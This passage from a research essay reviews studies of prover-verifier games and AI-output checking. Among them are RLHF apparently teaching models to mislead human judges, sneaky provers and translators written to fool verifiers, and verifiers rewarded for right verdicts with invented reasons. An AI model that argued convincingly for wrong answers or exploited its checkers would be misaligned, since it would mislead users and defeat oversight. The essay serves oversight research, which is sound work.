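*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence on convincing errors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model usually learns to get high scores from a *reward model* trained to imitate human ratings.

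Wen and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them. The team had hired 45 and dropped those who did badly in a trial, especially people who agreed with every argument. In the second task, the model wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. To imitate people who check only simple cases, the team based the model's reward only on whether its program passed the two easiest tests.

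| Task | Source of the reward | People's error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Ratings of arguments about the stories | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions | General chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | The two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks themselves. In the first row, people ended up less accurate than chance. They were trying at least as hard as before, since the readers used their full three minutes and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. Those programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the programmers relied on running their own tests, and wrong programs often passed them all.

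Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models misled people far less often, which seems to conflict with the drop in legibility that Kirchner and colleagues found at OpenAI. But Kirchner and colleagues give a single accuracy figure for right and wrong solutions together. The two findings are compatible if their contractors' extra errors came mostly from rejecting right solutions as unreadable. Similarly, on the story questions, people found the correctness-trained model's arguments unconvincing and often chose "not sure".

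Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of the result to serious bugs. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly. The reward model didn't see the story, so it could only judge how plausible an argument sounded.

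They repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model, complete stories and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the human study or retrain models in the other two settings.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. The team argues that the set-up is realistic because developers with limited computing power often truncate text and real judges have no time to check long documents.

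The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but in the human tests, readers who had the whole story still accepted many more wrong answers after training. The bug is also informative for prover-verifier games, because a judge that can't see the evidence can reward only plausibility, and the arguments it rewarded also persuaded people who could see the evidence. The criticism applies less to the programming result. The code cut roughly a third of the programming problems, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there.

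### Giving a verdict and understanding the reason

A contractor who clicks "true" may have followed the argument, or may only have recognised a familiar layout and a plausible number. Kirchner and colleagues asked contractors to judge the whole solution, but correctness in the game depends only on the final answer. A contractor who rejected the solution that swaps the two multiples and still reaches 45 would have followed the instructions but been counted as wrong. Researchers could test understanding by asking people to point out the faulty step or to apply the method to a slightly different problem.

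Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems that their judges mostly couldn't solve. The judges were high-school graduates, who assessed the model DeepSeek R1's answers to questions from a hard engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 people saw one kind of explanation, and each person earned a bonus for every correct verdict.

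| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.06 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.21 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.15 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.16 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.21 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this, because the full reasoning gives the same J. It led people to accept more right answers and no more wrong ones. But each rate comes from about 100 verdicts and is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the study can't establish a ranking.

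In this study, people rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for seeing how the model had reached its answer, although a different model wrote it after the answer was given. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful. Their verdicts were less accurate when they found it helpful, at 56% compared with 67%.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for deliberately flawed chains of reasoning, where people who trusted the model more detected fewer errors. Leaving out a step hardly reduced people's trust, apparently because they assumed the step was too obvious to mention. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people knew that an AI system lacked an important piece of information that they had. They still agreed with it more often when they saw its reasoning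 (81.3% of the time for a brief version and 81.7% for a long one) than when they didn't (77.3%).

### Expert readers

Specialists can catch errors that fool AI judges. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of AI judges on university-level proofs, includes an algebra problem that asks for a proof of a false statement. Some models "proved" it by inventing properties of the objects involved. Nearly every leading AI judge gave these proofs 0.9 out of 1, while the human graders gave them 0. This is a single problem, though, and nobody had trained the provers to deceive.

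Experts have also described what unsound proofs from recent AI systems look like. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), two or three referees checked each of 39 solutions by four AI systems to ten mathematical problems. The referees repeatedly found that the systems explained the routine parts in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest steps. Some solutions attributed a key claim to "standard arguments" or cited a paper that did not contain it. A hurried reader could check most of such a proof, find no mistake, and never test the step the result depends on.

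## Later training runs with other models and other rewards

OpenAI's helpful prover became easier to check, but it solved only about 60% of the test problems, compared with 80% for a prover trained only for correctness. One explanation for this legibility tax is that a single model has to both find the answer and convince a weak reader in the same text. Yegon Kim and Juho Lee test that explanation in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* by giving the two tasks to different models.

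### A solver and two translators

Kim and Lee first train a *solver* to reach the right final answer, then freeze it. A *translator* rewrites the solver's solution for a small verifier. In its faithful role, the translator should keep the solver's answer, whether right or wrong. In its sneaky role, it also receives the true answer and argues for a different one. Without the true answer, it would have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.

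The decoupled game also changes the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues require the helpful prover to be right on every problem, but a model can get some problems wrong and still write checkable proofs for the others. Kim and Lee therefore require only that the verifier accept the faithful translation whenever the translation's answer is right. Soundness still requires the verifier to reject every possible wrong solution.

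Let $s$ be the solver's solution to problem $x$, $y$ the true answer, $\tau$ the faithful translator and $\tau'$ the sneaky one. Let $f$ be 1 if a translation keeps the solver's answer and 0 otherwise, and let $c$ mark correctness as before. The translators' combined reward is

$$R_T = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(v(x,\tau(s)),\,f(s,\tau(s)))\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(v(x,\tau'(s,y)),\,1-c(x,\tau'(s,y)))\big],$$

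where $r$ meets the same alignment and convincingness conditions as in OpenAI's game. Kim and Lee prove that a verifier and a faithful translator belong to a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound.

The proof follows the earlier one, with one new case. If the solver is wrong, both translators argue for a wrong answer. A sound verifier gives each of them a score of 0, so neither can gain by writing something else. At equilibrium, the verifier accepts the faithful translation if the solver is right and rejects it if the solver is wrong. This is more useful than the original equilibrium, where the helpful prover is never wrong and the verifier never has to reject its solutions.

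The theorem has the same weaknesses as its predecessor, and a vacuous translation can still satisfy it.

### The reward when the solver is wrong

Kim and Lee train with a version of the SRC reward. The translator writes four translations of each solution in one role, and $v'$ is a translation's score after the four scores are rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A translation earns −2 if it breaks its role or scores at or below average. Otherwise, a sneaky translation earns $v'$, and a faithful one earns $v'$ if the solver was right and $-v'$ if the solver was wrong.

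Suppose that all four translations keep to their role and the verifier scores them evenly spaced.

| Rescaled score | Sneaky | Faithful, solver right | Faithful, solver wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| −0.45 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.34 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Kim and Lee don't explain the change of sign. They probably made it because the faithful translator would otherwise learn to make the solver's mistakes convincing, which is the sneaky translator's job. SRC penalised the helpful prover's convincing errors in the same way.

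The change of sign removes the incentive to make a wrong answer as convincing as possible, but it doesn't train the translator to make the error visible. With four translations, a rescaled score can't exceed about 1.73, so $-v'$ is always higher than −2. Even when the solver is wrong, an above-average score therefore earns more than a below-average one, and the best result is a score just above average. The faithful translator can also identify wrong solutions only from what it detects in the text.

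Like SRC in the OpenAI study, the reward breaks both conditions of the theorem. When the solver is wrong, a more convincing faithful translation can earn less, and an unfaithful translation earns the same −2 as a faithful one with a low score.

### Accuracy without the tax

The solver and translators started from Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from 2023, and the verifier from the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. Kim and Lee used 16,000 grade-school maths problems, half for the verifier and half for the other models. They ran eight rounds, and in each one they started again from the untrained translator and verifier. The newest translations always made up more than half of the verifier's data.

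| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary helpful-and-sneaky game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so the system lost almost no accuracy. This was almost certain from the start, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. It is still uncertain whether the translations became easier to check.

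Kim and Lee's evidence is thin. They plot only the first two rounds, and the sneaky translator took longer to succeed in the second round than in the first. They report the verifier's average scores but not how many right and wrong solutions it accepted, and they ran no test with people. They judge from sample outputs that the faithful translations became shorter and better structured. A preliminary run with an even smaller verifier, Qwen2-0.5B, showed little of this improvement.

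One of their samples is less encouraging than they suggest. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The answer is 42 + 126 = 168. Before training, the faithful translator was wordy but included this addition. In round 8, it gives the 42, calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then states the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation from the same round also gives 42 and 126, but states the answer as 126.

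The two solutions differ mainly in wording and the last line, so a verifier can't tell them apart by checking the written steps. It has to recognize that the question asks for a total and do the addition itself. That is easy here, but on a harder problem the missing step might be the one the reader needed. The example shows that a translation can get shorter and tidier while giving less support for its answer, though a single example can't show how often training removed a decisive step.

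Decoupling may also help when a verifier recognises who wrote the solution. In OpenAI's game, the helpful prover was usually right, so its style was a good guide to correctness. Here style is a less reliable guide, because the faithful translator also has to argue for the solver's mistakes. If the solver is right on 57% of the verifier's problems and the sneaky translator is always wrong, a verifier that accepts everything in the faithful style will accept 30% of all wrong solutions. However, Kim and Lee didn't measure separability.

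### What the ordinary game's 22.3% leaves open

The comparison with the ordinary game overstates the benefit of decoupling. The solver had up to 8 passes through its data in which only correctness counted, and it could reason at length before the translator wrote the proof. The ordinary game's prover had neither advantage. It started each round from a model that solved 9.6% of problems, and it wrote its proof directly. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the missing reasoning step could be another main cause of the low score. Letting the ordinary prover reason privately before writing a proof would show how much of the gap comes from the combined reward.

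Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game also differed from OpenAI's in its models, prompts, reinforcement-learning method and verifier loss, and it gave the sneaky prover the true answer. They stopped the game in the fourth round because the sneaky prover failed to match the helpful prover's scores within the allotted training. The drop from 57.0% to 22.3% therefore can't be used to estimate the legibility tax in OpenAI's models, where the gap was about 20 points.

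Another reason to keep the verifier's reward away from the model that solves the problem is that people may want to read that model's reasoning to find out what it intends to do. If training rewards the reasoning for scoring well with a verifier, the model could learn to leave out whatever lowers the score without changing what it does. In the decoupled game, the verifier's scores train only the translator, and the solver's reward depends only on its final answer.

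This argument is plausible, but grade-school maths can't test it because the solver has no intentions worth hiding. The separation also protects only the solver's own text. A reader who sees only the translation learns whether the answer holds up, but not how the solver found it or what it left out.

### A generator and a verifier without a sneaky role

Most recent systems that train a verifier together with a prover have no sneaky role. The wrong solutions are the prover's own failures, as in the first round of the OpenAI experiments. This simplifies training, but it gives the verifier fewer errors written to deceive it, and the system needs another way to keep the verdicts informative.

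*RL Tango* (2025) trains two 7-billion-parameter models, a generator and a verifier, in alternation on maths problems with known answers. The verifier judges each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The generator's reward combines the answer key with the verifier's step judgements. The verifier receives 1 for a correct verdict and up to 0.8 for following the required format, which includes a justification for every step.

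The verifier quickly collapsed to calling every solution incorrect, which was usually right because most early solutions were wrong. The researchers fixed this by weighting each solution in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of solutions in its class, correct or incorrect. If 10 of 100 solutions are correct, each correct one counts three times as much as each incorrect one, and correct solutions make up 25% of the total weight instead of 10%. The researchers also trained the verifier alone for 40 steps before using its judgements to guide the generator.

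Adding the verifier to a standard reinforcement-learning method raised the generator's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 37.0% to 46.1%. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, accuracy rose from 10% to 20%, or from three problems to six. These scores measure final answers, so they show that the step judgements helped the generator learn but not that its reasoning was sound.

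The reward does not check whether the verifier's justifications are true. A verifier that reached the right verdict would receive the full reward even if it wrote plausible but false justifications for each step. The main reassurance is that the trained verifier scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, the set of solutions with marked errors. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a related model that the researchers prompted to do the same task, scored 32.6. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a verifier that always gave the same verdict would score 0.

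The verifier therefore learned to locate errors without labels for individual steps, though far from reliably. During training, the researchers reduced the weight of its judgements in the generator's reward from 0.1 to 0.001 because they worried that the generator would learn to exploit the verifier. By the end, the answer key supplied nearly all of the reward.

### Checking the verifier's reasons

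A proof often has no final answer to compare with a key, so its verifier needs labels from experts or other models. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and score it 1 if it was rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The first version was rewarded for matching the experts' score, so it could give a flawed proof the right low score and invent the reason.

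Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a *meta-verifier*, a second model that checks whether the problems in the verifier's list exist and justify the score. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses to provide its training data. The verifier's reward then became

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Because the reward terms are multiplied, a correct score with invented reasons earns nothing if the meta-verifier detects them. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. But the meta-verifier measured that rise, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. Some of the improvement could come from learning what the meta-verifier rates highly, so ratings by experts who took no part in the training would be better evidence.

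Meta-verification is also less useful when the verifier accepts a proof, because the verifier then lists no problems and leaves little to check. It may have checked the argument or accepted the proof because the theorem was familiar. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the same idea to a verifier of images and requires a reason only for negative verdicts.

The proof generator in DeepSeekMath-V2 starts each round from the verifier's weights. When Shao and colleagues prompted an early generator to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They responded by rewarding honest self-assessment. The proof's score counts for 76% of the reward and the quality of the self-assessment for 24%. A generator that writes a worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if it identifies the flaws accurately and 0 if it rates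 the proof perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1.

In the last two rounds, models replaced the human labellers. The system produced many analyses of each new proof, had the meta-verifier check those that reported a problem, and gave the proof the lowest score that enough valid analyses supported. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof received a score of 1. A flawed proof would therefore have entered the training data as correct if every analysis missed the flaw. In the helpful-and-sneaky game, by contrast, the answer key labels a wrong solution as wrong however convincing it is. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements, but they give no figure.

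The strongest evidence for the verifier is the finished system's performance on competition problems. For each problem, the system refined proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or the system reached a limit. Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a US undergraduate competition. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. The search could not have reached these results if the verifier's verdicts had been uninformative, but nobody had trained the generator to slip false proofs past the verifier.

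### How often right verdicts have wrong reasons

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap that meta-verification is meant to close. Eleven models judged 888 model-written proofs of university-level theorems. Experts had already analysed every proof, and a separate model compared each judge's reasons with the experts' analysis. Its assessments agreed with human assessments of the same comparisons 96.7% of the time.

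When only the verdict counted, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. When its reasons also had to be right, the figure fell to 55.1%. The average drop across the models was 12.3 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 had a smaller drop, from 37.9% to 35.0%, but only because it rejected so few invalid proofs. It accepted 96.4% of valid proofs and 62.1% of invalid ones.

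Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier and tested it on 94 proofs not used in its training. Each table row after the second adds to the row above it, except that the reward for verdict and reasons replaces the reward for the verdict alone.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.1% | 51.6% | 0.28 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 0.33 |
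| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 0.38 |
| More expert labels | 56.8% | 79.8% | 0.37 |
| More correct proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 0.58 |
| All of eight checks must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 0.64 |

Rewarding the reasons improved the verdicts a little, from 67.3% to 72.1%, but that difference is fewer than five proofs in this test set. Balancing the data helped most. The extra labels covered mostly invalid proofs and pushed the verifier towards rejecting everything, as also happened with RL Tango's verifier. Kong and colleagues corrected this by having models repair faulty proofs and adding the repaired versions as correct examples.

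The last row uses what *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) calls pessimistic verification, which checks a proof several times and rejects it if any check finds an error. With eight checks, 15% of invalid proofs still passed. Almost none would have passed if each check had independently missed errors 23% of the time. Most of the invalid proofs that pass one check therefore pass all eight, and these are the proofs a sneaky prover would look for. More checks by the same model would add little.

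*LeanPRM* (2026) uses a reward that discourages the verifier from giving every step the same verdict. The verifier labels each step of a proof as correct or faulty. For a flawed proof, the step reward is the share of correct steps it labels correct multiplied by the share of faulty steps it labels faulty. In a ten-step proof with one error, calling every step correct gives 90% accuracy but a step reward of 0, and calling every step faulty also gives a step reward of 0. The verifier gets no reward if it omits its reasoning section, but this rule only checks that the section exists, so it can't prevent invented reasons.

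### Prover and verifier without training

The version of the game that needs the least compute skips training and prompts two existing models to play the roles. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) asked whether the verifier's verdict in this version separates reliable answers from unreliable ones. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its choice with three to five smaller claims. The verifier can accept, reject or challenge the weakest claim, and in most set-ups the exchange ends after at most 12 verifier turns. Sedoc and colleagues trust an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

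The table gives results on GPQA Diamond.

| Prover | Verifier | Answers trusted | Accuracy when trusted | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same model, same reply | 63% | 83.9% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5, must challenge first | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
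| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5-pro, up to six attempts | 75% | 97.3% | 80.0% |

The verdict was informative for the Claude and GPT pairs. The answers that Flash-Lite endorsed were correct 97.3% of the time, but its endorsement added little information, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on about 94% of all the questions and the answers that Flash-Lite didn't endorse were nearly as accurate. When one model played both roles in a single reply, it accepted every answer until Sedoc and colleagues required it to raise at least one challenge.

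The exact figures for the Claude pair are not stable. In a later paper by the same team, Zhang and colleagues report 93.5% accuracy on the 55% of answers that Haiku accepted unchanged and 51.1% on the rest, a difference of 42 points (95% confidence interval 31 to 54). For Gemini and Flash-Lite, the interval includes zero.

Asking the prover the same question eight times and trusting only unanimous answers worked about as well. For Sonnet, 72% of the answers were unanimous, and 91.5% of those were right. That is better than Haiku achieved at similar coverage, but it took eight model calls, while the exchange with Haiku took three to six. The two methods partly complement each other, since the 54% of answers that passed both tests were right 96.3% of the time. When the eight samples disagreed, Haiku's verdict didn't help. The answers it endorsed were right 59.1% of the time and the others 58.8%,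 though there were only 56 such questions.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the result depended on the verifier, as the acceptance rates for Haiku and Gemini had suggested. Sonnet's trusted answers were 7 points less accurate than the others, while those of GPT-5.5, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, were 28 points more accurate. Sedoc and colleagues suggest using the collapse of this accuracy gap as a warning that needs no answer key. But calculating the gap requires correct answers, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so a user with new questions wouldn't see it collapse.

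All of these runs rest on the assumption that the prover defends the answer it judges correct. Zhang and colleagues dropped that assumption in two further tests on GPQA Diamond. In both, Sonnet had the right answer, but they instructed it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%) in the first test. In the second, they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and asked for a convincing defence, and Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 runs (9.1%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

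In the ordinary runs, Haiku had accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 honest mistakes, or 15%. Sonnet makes its honest mistakes on hard questions, where Haiku is also likely to struggle, while the deception tests included all the easy ones, so the higher rate doesn't show that lies are easier to catch than mistakes. Sonnet was also following a prompt and had no training against Haiku's verdicts. In OpenAI's experiments, the sneaky prover found its most convincing errors only after many steps of such training, so 6% and 9% are better read as lower limits on what a prover trained to deceive could achieve.
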